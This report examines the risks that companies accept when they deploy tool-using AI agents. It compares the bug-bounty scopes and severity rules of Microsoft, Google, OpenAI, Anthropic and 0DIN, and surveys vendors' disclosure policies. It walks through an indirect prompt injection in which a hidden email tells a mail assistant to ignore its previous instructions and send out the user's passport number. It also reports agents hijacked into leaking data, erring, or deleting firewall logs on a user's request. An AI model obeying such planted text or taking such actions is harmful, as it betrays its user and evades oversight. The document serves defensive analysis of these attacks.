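# Which risks companies accept when they deploy tool-using AI agents

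## Residual risk in tool-using agents and how to read a company's line

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, sending messages, opening web pages or changing files. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as one or more generative models plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, is a typical example. Its tools include a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connectors to a user's other accounts, such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

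The same connections let an agent do damage. It can follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email, or delete the wrong folder by mistake. Safeguards make both failures rarer, but no known safeguard prevents either entirely, so some risk remains when a company releases or uses an agent. The company's line is the boundary between the failures it commits to fixing and those it only makes less likely, tolerates or leaves to its customers. Outsiders have to work out where that line is from several kinds of public document.

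### Residual risk and risk acceptance

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), sets out the four standard responses to a risk. An organisation can avoid it by giving up the activity, reduce it with safeguards (the guide's term is "mitigate"), transfer part of the consequences to another party such as an insurer, or accept it and do nothing further except monitor it. For example, a company considering whether to give an AI assistant access to staff mailboxes could avoid the risk by leaving the mailboxes unconnected, reduce it by having a person approve each outgoing message, or transfer part of it by buying cyber insurance, though no insurer can take over the loss of customers' trust. If the company accepts the risk, it connects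 the mailboxes and monitors what happens.

A sample risk register in the same guide shows what a finished decision looks like. An invented organisation rates the theft of a PC from its reception area at 0.75 for likelihood and 0.1 for impact. Multiplying these gives an exposure of 7.5%, which counts as low. The organisation accepts the risk, spends nothing on it and names one employee as its owner. It rates ransomware in its financial systems at 0.9 on both scales and spends $3.7 million on mitigation.

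The international standard ISO 31073, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk acceptance more narrowly than everyday speech does, as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Under the standard, accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. By this definition, a company has not accepted a risk it never noticed, even if it bears the consequences. According to a note in the standard, residual risk can include such unidentified risks. A risk register entry like the one for the stolen PC, with a decision and an owner, would be good evidence of acceptance, but registers are internal documents that outsiders rarely see.

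### How an email can take over an assistant

The best-known attack on agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker and against its user. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses a mail assistant as its example. The version below adds some detail.

1. A user asks the assistant to summarise the day's unread mail and draft a reply to each message. The software around the model places this request in the model's input, after the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
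2. The model produces a command to fetch the mail. The software carries it out and adds the text of every message to the same input.
3. One message comes from a stranger. Below some ordinary text, perhaps in white letters on a white background, is a sentence telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's passport number to an outside address.
4. The model computes a likely continuation of everything in its input. Usually that will be the summary. Sometimes it will be a search for the passport number and a command to send it.
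5. The software sends the message, because the user has given the assistant permission to send mail. To the mail server it looks like any other message from the account's owner.

The result is data exfiltration, which means private data has gone to someone who should not have it. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password.

The problem lies in the fourth step. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces it to the way language models process text. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email are all parts of that sequence. Developers can put tags around the email and train the model to give tagged text less authority. Both measures help, but they only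 make the model less likely to follow the tagged text, and nothing in the system prevents it from doing so. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper, also attributes the problem to instructions and data sharing the agent's context "without an enforced boundary between them".

More training of the same kind may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

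Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an assistant that ignored every instruction in incoming mail would be bad at its job, because real mail is full of legitimate requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the assistant should go ahead. If it is invented, the same email is an attack, and the assistant often has no way to check. They give what they call an informal argument that any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some genuine requests.

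They also wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two injection detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test was a little unfair to the detectors, because they were given only the email, and whether a reply is appropriate depends on what the user asked for. The models' own results are more worrying. When the user had asked only for a summary, an open Llama model still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and a version trained to resist injection replied to 88%. In a separate test, an automated attacker that kept adjusting its false context reached an attack success rate (the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wanted) of 96.7%. Fixed attacks had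 succeeded against the same email assistant less than 1% of the time.

Firm limits therefore have to come from the ordinary software around the model. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule the mail assistant could read the stranger's message and draft an answer, but the user would have to press "send". Willison has also named a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in a session without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, called both ideas helpful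 but incomplete because researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

David C advises owners of such systems to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and to consider not using a language model if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States go further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant with free access to a working mailbox does not meet that standard.

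### Attackers, users and the agent's own errors

Hidden instructions are only one source of harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025), on an early agent that operated a web browser, divides the risks by whether they come from the website, the user or the model. This division fits most agents if "website" is widened to include any outside party who can put text in front of the agent.

In the mail example, an outside attacker targets the user, whereas in misuse the user wants the harm and the victim is usually someone else. OpenAI's example of misuse is a request to order a regulated chemical for delivery to a home address. Users who are refused may try a jailbreak, a prompt they use to get a model to break its content rules.

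Agents can cause problems by mistake, even when no one intends harm. Before adding any safeguards to Operator, OpenAI tested it on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five included sending an email to the wrong recipient and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. The model is now nearly two years old, so these figures don't indicate current error rates, but the kinds of mistake are still instructive.

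An agent that sends an email to the wrong person by mistake can leak the same data as one that has been hijacked. This report separates the sources of risk because different safeguards act on them, and because a company can take a firm position on one and none on another. Refusals are meant to prevent misuse. To limit errors, OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations, in which the agent asks the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from errors by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, its Operator agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it.

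Some cases fall between the categories. The six agencies describe an employee who tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs and does so. Here the user is attacking their own employer. Official inquiries also draw their own boundaries. NIST's request for information covers hostile data and misbehaviour by uncompromised models, but not the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

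### Five labels for a company's line

Much of the public evidence comes from institutions developed for ordinary software. A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers for reporting flaws within a stated scope. A CVE record gives a software vulnerability a public identifier and entry, which defenders use to track it. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. A security boundary is a separation that a vendor promises to enforce, so crossing it counts as a flaw to be fixed.

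A vendor can decline to fix a flaw even when it has a high score. The security firm LayerX found that a single calendar entry could run an attacker's code on the computer of someone using Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that link Anthropic's Claude model to other programs. The flaw scored 10, but according to LayerX, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic declined to fix it because the extensions were working as designed.

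Five labels cover the positions that a company can take in public on a given risk.

| Label | What the company does | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a vulnerability | Treats the behaviour as a defect and changes the product to stop it | A patch, a security advisory, a CVE record |
| Reduced without a guarantee | Adds safeguards and concedes that some failures will get past them | A test result above zero, a warning beside a new safeguard |
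| Accepted in writing | States that it knows of the risk and will leave the behaviour as it is | A reply that the behaviour is intended, an exclusion with reasons |
| Passed to the user or customer | Leaves the safeguard or the consequences to somebody else | A permission prompt, a setting, a contract term |
| Not mentioned | Takes no position in its public documents | None |

Each label applies to one risk in one product at one time, and a single measure can fit two labels. For example, requiring the user to confirm before the agent sends something reduces the risk of error and also leaves the last check to the user. "Accepted in writing" is weaker than acceptance in a risk register because a public statement seldom names the risk's owner. "Passed to the user or customer" is also looser than the textbook idea of transfer. ISO 31073 defines risk sharing as an agreed distribution of risk,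 and a user who clicks "allow" in the middle of a task may not have agreed to bear any.

Avoidance has no label because it should leave no risk behind, though in practice it can. OpenAI decided that Operator should not buy or sell stocks at all, but it relied partly on the model to refuse high-risk tasks of this kind, and the model refused 94% of them in testing. To that extent, the policy reduces the risk rather than avoiding it.

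The documents differ in what they establish. Bug-bounty rules show which flaws a company will pay researchers to report, but the company may well fix flaws it does not pay for. Product documentation and default settings show what an agent may do unless somebody intervenes, though seldom how often it goes wrong. Test results give a failure rate, which depends heavily on the attacks chosen. The assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested looks safe or hopeless depending on which of their two figures one quotes. A dispute over a reported flaw shows what a company decided in a specific case, but often the only detailed account comes from the finder, who has an interest in making the flaw look serious. An incident proves that the safeguards failed at least once, but not that anyone had decided beforehand to take the risk.

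"Not mentioned" is the hardest label to interpret. The company may have dealt with the risk and seen no reason to write about it, or may have told only customers under contract. It may have judged the risk too small to record, since Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to leave very low exposures off the register. It may also have kept the information secret for security reasons. In its request, NIST asks which disclosures about agents might themselves create new vulnerabilities. Or the company may never have thought of the risk. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the public record alone, so the lack of a mention does not prove that the company neglected the risk.

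Silence about residual risk doesn't count in the company's favor either. The outcomes listed in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, as reproduced by Unified Compliance, include documenting residual risks to both buyers and end users of AI systems. When a vendor doesn't mention a risk as widely known as prompt injection, its customers have to decide how to handle it without the vendor's estimate of the risk.

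## What bug-bounty rules and severity tables cover

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published bug-bounty rules for their AI products. Microsoft also has a severity table, which ranks reported flaws by the harm they could do. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI ask for reports of attacks in which an attacker's text makes a user's agent leak data or take a harmful action. Anthropic's published policy does not mention such attacks, although the company has accepted reports of them. All four companies reject most jailbreak reports. Their rules differ on how reliably an attack must work, how much the victim may contribute to it, and who is responsible once a user has switched off a safeguard.

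### Injection rated by its effects

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems is the most explicit of these documents. Microsoft counts injected instructions as a vulnerability when they make the model produce unintended output with "a specific security impact". The severity rating depends on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do.

| What the injection lets an attacker do | What the victim has to do | Rating |
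|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | One or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Not specified | Neither of these |

Critical and Important are the top two of Microsoft's four severity ratings. If a stranger's email makes a mail assistant send out the user's passport number while summarising the inbox, the flaw is probably Critical, because the user never clicked anything in the message. If the attack works only after the user follows a link, the rating drops to Important. A flaw that only lets an email make the summary false gets neither rating.

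When Microsoft introduced the table in 2023, it explained in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. Microsoft also excluded attacks whose results only the attacker sees. The 2023 version rated the extraction of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) by how sensitive the prompt was. Under the current table, extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, but reconstructing another user's confidential input still rates as Important.

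Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, including Copilot Mode in the Edge browser. "Inference manipulation", the class that contains prompt injection, earns up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one. Code injection earns up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw and $20,000 for an Important one. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher whose prompt injection exposes private data might argue for the information-disclosure rate of $12,000 or $6,000. Even then, a Critical prompt injection would earn less than half as much as a Critical code injection. The gap is only a rough guide to Microsoft's priorities, since a bounty also reflects how hard a type of flaw is to find.

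Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports of injections with no security impact on users other than the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, or cases where the model only pretends to run code. The same goes for flaws that depend on "extensive or unlikely user actions", flaws already known to the wider security community, and categories for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection as a whole fits the last two descriptions. Microsoft offers bounties for it, so the company presumably applies these exclusions to particular techniques, but the wording gives it wide discretion to decline reports. The latest revision, on 20 October 2026, only added a reference to the requirements for a complete report.

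Google also bases its rewards on an attack's effects. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened on 6 October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the program has eight categories. The top one is "rogue actions", attacks that change the state of a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". A report of such an attack earns up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty.

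How much Google pays also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers. The $20,000 maximum applies to flagship products, including the Gemini apps and the AI features in Search and the main Workspace applications. The maximum for rogue actions in standard products, such as the coding agent Jules, is $15,000. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a cap of $5,000 for phishing, model theft and context manipulation. Context manipulation appears to cover attacks that make a lasting change to the information a victim's assistant uses, so Google will pay something for manipulation even when nothing is stolen.

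Chrome's own reward programme now includes categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* linked the top reward to the risk that hidden instructions in web pages might manipulate browsing agents.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Several news reports misstated the scope of Google's October 2025 programme. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were all out of scope. If that were true, Google would pay nothing for prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents.

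Google's own examples contradict this. According to OODA Loop's *googles ai bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k*, qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a DEF CON 34 presentation, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo described the programme as covering data theft and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection". Two years before the programme opened, Google (2023) published criteria that already covered injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of their accounts.

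Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks that only produce objectionable or inaccurate content. The confusion probably arose because "prompt injection" can refer to either the technique or its results. Both articles also list data exfiltration as a qualifying attack, and indirect injection is an obvious way to carry it out.

At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and received over $400,000, according to Google. By October, the company put its total payments for AI-related issues at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo payments, most of the money came from that event.

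### Abuse risks and jailbreaks

Before October 2025, Google handled AI reports under its abuse programme, whose rules draw a distinction that is useful for agents. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define a security vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in a feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections to limit its exploitation at scale. One of Google's examples is a social app that shows users which of their contacts have joined. The feature is harmless in normal use, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to compile a database of the app's members. A quota makes this harder.

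An assistant that reads incoming mail and acts on it looks much like an abuse risk in this sense, because reading strangers' text is part of its function and the safeguards limit the resulting harm without removing the cause. The National Cyber Security Centre reasons similarly when it advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk. Google nevertheless seems to treat a hijack as a vulnerability when the effect is serious enough, even though the weakness that made it possible remains. TechRadar gives Google's category codes as S1, S2 and A1 to A6, where S and A appear to stand for security and abuse, and rogue actions are S1.

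The older rules also show how Google set rewards for reports of risks it didn't expect to eliminate. It rated each report for probability and impact, and rewards ranged from a maximum of $13,337 when both were high to public credit without money when both were low. The probability rating accounted for what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice.

Google excludes jailbreaks from the new programme partly for practical reasons. It told researchers that a vulnerability programme was not "the right format" for problems with content. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the feedback button inside each product records the context and model version, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. A bounty programme suits flaws that an engineer can fix one at a time, but the remedy they describe for these problems is long-term safety training across the whole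 model.

The other companies also handle jailbreaks through separate channels. Microsoft decides whether problems with content are in scope for investigation but gives them no severity rating, and its Copilot bounty doesn't normally pay for them. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but invited researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns, such as one on biological risks in ChatGPT agent. Anthropic also keeps jailbreaks out of its main bounty. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many questions, against its defences for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main programmes therefore usually won't pay a user who talks an agent into an ordinary fraud and reports it.

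### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to take reports of serious risks that might not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It runs alongside the company's existing Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports from one to the other. For agents, OpenAI listed three kinds of behaviour:

- An attacker's text "reliably" hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.
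- An agent performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An agent does something else that is potentially harmful. The report must show that the harm is plausible and material.

OpenAI did not explain the 50% rule in its announcement. A plausible reason is that a language model's answers to the same input vary. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, staff may fail to reproduce it and will find it hard to tell whether a fix has worked.

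Attackers don't need a success rate that high. If an injected email succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% at the seventh email. Sending the same email once to each of 10,000 users would hijack about 1,000 agents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether a researcher could meet the threshold by presenting the seven emails as a single attack.

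The success rate also depends on how hard someone has looked for a good attack. The email assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but an attacker that kept adjusting its approach almost always succeeded. A researcher who tried only the fixed attacks would have had nothing to report to a programme that requires a 50% success rate, even though the assistant was just as vulnerable.

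Microsoft and Anthropic ask for reproducible reports, but their published rules don't set a percentage of attempts in which an attack must succeed. Google's old probability rating was more flexible, since a report of an unlikely attack could still earn a bounty if the impact was high.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty for exceptional findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Base amounts are up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). OpenAI also planned temporary campaigns with higher rewards for flaws in new features.

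### Permissions and settings in Claude Code

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its paid bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty policy Anthropic published that day is most specific about Claude Code, the company's coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer.

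Claude Code can show a permission prompt before it runs a command, and Anthropic's policy treats ways to bypass this prompt as vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that it was working on a more comprehensive fix for these bypasses and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Researchers could still report a bypass, but they had less reason to expect payment.

Anthropic takes a different position on the policy's "auto-accept-edits" mode, which lets Claude Code change any file in its working folder. Other software on the computer may later run some of those files. Anthropic says this behaviour is the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on and is "not considered to be a vulnerability". The company has therefore accepted the risk in writing and passed it to the user. The policy makes no exception for edits prompted by someone else's text. If a developer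 in this mode asks Claude Code to read a web page, hidden instructions on the page could make it add an attacker's code to a script that the developer runs every morning. On a literal reading, Anthropic wouldn't count the behaviour that allowed this as a vulnerability.

Two smaller Anthropic rules also affect agents. For one month after a feature's release as a beta or research preview, Anthropic treats reports about it as "non-core", presumably a lower-paid class. OpenAI, by contrast, plans campaigns that would pay extra for flaws in new features. Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, though the product itself may stay the same.

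The policy text does not mention prompt injection, browser agents or connectors (links between Claude and outside services). It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", which a strict reader could take to include injection, because every hijack begins with a model's response. The policy also relies on a separate definition of core assets, which may name more products. In practice, Anthropic has accepted more than the text suggests. After the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude to upload a user's private data to his own account, the company began to treat such vulnerabilities as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that all three companies had paid for findings about their agents.

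### One attack under four sets of rules

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose each company makes a browsing agent with the same flaw, and its bug-bounty programme covers that agent. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to open a private file in the user's connected storage and send the contents to an attacker's server. In three out of ten trials, the agent does so without asking for approval.

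| Company | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | In scope, rated Important or Critical | Whether asking for the summary counts as user interaction |
| Google | In scope as theft of sensitive data | How sensitive the file is, and which tier the product is in |
| OpenAI | Out of scope as the rule is written | The attack works 30% of the time and the rule requires 50% |
| Anthropic | Unclear from the policy, probably in scope in practice | Whether Anthropic treats the leak as a security flaw or as a model response |

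Under Microsoft's table, the flaw's severity depends on whether the user's request counts as interaction, which is ambiguous. The agent would not have opened the page without the request, but the user did nothing unusual and never approved the leak. If Microsoft counts the request as interaction, the flaw is Important, and the highest Copilot award would be $4,000 as inference manipulation or $6,000 as information disclosure. If it does not, the highest awards would be $8,000 and $12,000.

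Google would pay up to $15,000 before bonuses if the agent were a flagship or standard product. OpenAI would give the opposite answer if the attack worked in six trials instead of three, although the leaked file would do the user no more harm. Anthropic might close the report as a duplicate if the product were Claude Code and the attack got around the permission prompt. If the agent were a browser extension in its first month of beta, Anthropic would treat the report as non-core.

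A fifth possible buyer is 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) announced on 26 March 2026 that the programme would start accepting reports on agents, initially covering 29 products, including coding agents and browsers. 0DIN sorts violations into reading private data, changing data, and executing code or commands. It then considers how serious the impact is, how the attack reaches the victim, and how many products the attack affects.

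The 0DIN scheme resolves the ambiguity about clicks by adding a middle level. An attack rates high if it needs no action from the victim, medium if it relies on a routine action such as visiting a page, and low if the attacker must talk the victim into a specific step. 0DIN pays nothing if the victim has to paste the attacker's prompt into the agent. The leaked file would therefore be a "read" violation rated medium for delivery, and it would be worth more if the same page also worked on other vendors' agents. Eddings sets no minimum success rate for agent attacks.

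0DIN's *Program Scope* gives a general price scale from $500 to $15,000 and lists Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, among its targets. It also lists $100 for extracting a system prompt, but marks this as not applicable for every model on the page. A payment from 0DIN shows that an outside buyer finds a flaw valuable, but it doesn't commit the vendor to fixing the flaw, so it is weak evidence of which risks the vendor accepts.

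### Failures that the shared tests leave out

The programmes share a few tests, although no company states them all in one place. An attack should harm somebody other than the attacker, have a concrete effect and work again when the company tries it. Companies also favour flaws that they can fix separately. Each test excludes some failures that matter in agents.

Requiring a victim other than the attacker excludes most misuse, since a person who gets an agent to order a regulated chemical is both the attacker and the user. It also excludes mistakes, because they involve no attacker. When an agent emails the wrong person, somebody is harmed, but Microsoft's injection ratings all describe what a flaw "allows an attacker" to do. OpenAI's third category is the clearest exception among the four. It covers any potentially harmful action by an agent if the harm is plausible and material, and doesn't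 mention an attacker, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder might qualify.

Rules that require a concrete effect exclude attacks that only change what the user believes. For example, a web page could make an agent recommend a fraudulent supplier or omit a critical review from a summary. The agent leaks and changes nothing, and the user makes the harmful decision. In 2023 Microsoft promised to rate a manipulated answer as more severe if other people saw it or if it fed into decisions that affected them. Microsoft's current table doesn't give manipulated output either of the top two severity ratings. Google's old rules covered injections into tools whose responses were used to make decisions that "directly affect victim users". Its new category for context manipulation may cover some of these cases if the manipulation persists.

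Companies have a practical reason to insist on proof of harm, because AI has made plausible reports easy to write. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That programme is separate from Google's bounty for AI products. Anthropic's policy requires a working proof of concept and lets the company close theoretical reports written by AI.

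Requiring bug reports to be reproducible excludes rare failures, including nearly all of an agent's own mistakes. A researcher who saw an agent set a reminder for the wrong date, as Operator did in OpenAI's tests, might never be able to reproduce the error. If each of a company's billion users gave an agent one task a day, an error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would happen about 10,000 times a day. To find and measure such errors, the company would need logs or large-scale tests rather than bounties.

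Of these tests, the preference for flaws that can be fixed separately is the least explicit. Only OpenAI states it as a condition, and it asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" only when a flaw falls outside its listed categories. The other companies reach similar results through their exclusions. Microsoft can decline a category while it looks for a broad mitigation, and Anthropic can close a report as a duplicate while it works on a general fix. Under its abuse rules, Google has never paid for issues it already knows about. AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a similar answer from Google to a report of injection in its Antigravity coding tool.

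These rules make sense for a company that doesn't want to pay repeatedly for the same weakness. They also exclude the underlying cause of prompt injection, which is that the model receives instructions and data in one sequence of text. A researcher can earn a bounty for reporting a web page that steals a file. The company may then block the route by which the file left or train the model to resist that wording, though Anthropic promises remediation only "to the extent feasible". Under the published rules, the company decides whether the next page with different wording is a new flaw or a known issue.

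## Surveys of what AI vendors' policies say and omit

Most AI vendors publish much less about flaws in their products than Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. The first survey's data end in August 2025 and the second's at the end of that year, so neither covers the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

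### How Piao, Li and Woods chose vendors and coded policies

The researchers chose vendors from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a reporting channel on bug-bounty platforms, through search engines, on the company's site and in security.txt, a standard file for listing where to report flaws.

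The survey found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors. About 40% of the full sample ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a vulnerability disclosure policy (published rules for reporting flaws) that offered no payment. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Some of the 96 may have a channel the search missed, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss it too.

The researchers then divided the 168 documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against security researchers who follow the rules. They used a keyword search to find passages about AI from 48 vendors and split these passages into 422 units. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then coded the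 rest.

Coverage varied widely by type of company. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws. Only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Many applications run on another company's model, so a researcher who hijacks an application may not know whether the flaw is in the application or the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors forward reports of such flaws or disclose whose model they use.

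### What the policies include and exclude

The table below shows how many times policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope, for the types most relevant to agents.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
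| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Policies never exclude flaws they describe by their effect on data or access, but they are less consistent about flaws they describe by technique or kind of content. This matches the rules at Microsoft and Google, which depend on what an attack achieves. It also makes the 10-to-4 split on prompt injection hard to interpret. If an injected web page makes an agent steal a file, the attack is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data, so a vendor that excludes injection by name might still accept the report. The coding scheme also uses a single prompt injection category for both hidden instructions in a stranger's email and prompts that users type themselves.

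The sample of 264 vendors yielded only 14 mentions of prompt injection, so classifying one of them differently would have moved the share in scope by seven percentage points. Some percentages also differ between pages of the paper. For example, the eligibility rate for hallucinations appears as both 17% and 14%, and the counts support 14%.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the result was not reproducible, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not patch it. These reasons imply different positions on residual risk. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off", which is close to a formal risk acceptance. A vendor that rejects a report because it can't reproduce the result may doubt that the flaw exists, so it has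 not necessarily accepted a risk. OpenAI's reason was that problems with models "cannot be fixed directly", which fits a risk that a company reduces without guaranteeing to eliminate it.

Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly pay the same as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price scale for both kinds, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The highest AI rewards never exceeded the highest rewards for ordinary flaws. These prices give little sign that vendors as a group treat AI flaws as less important, but only one vendor in eight had a public price to compare.

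### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 with detailed rules for AI flaws, 29 that add AI to their existing rules, 8 that send AI reports to a separate unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 whose policies have no AI content, 49 that use a bounty platform whose submission form lists AI flaws |
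| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel, 7 that explicitly refuse AI reports |

The label "restrictive" is misleading for most vendors in that category. The 96 without a channel have not refused anything in writing, so "not mentioned" describes them better. Only seven vendors explicitly refused, including the travel site Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which called its exclusion temporary.

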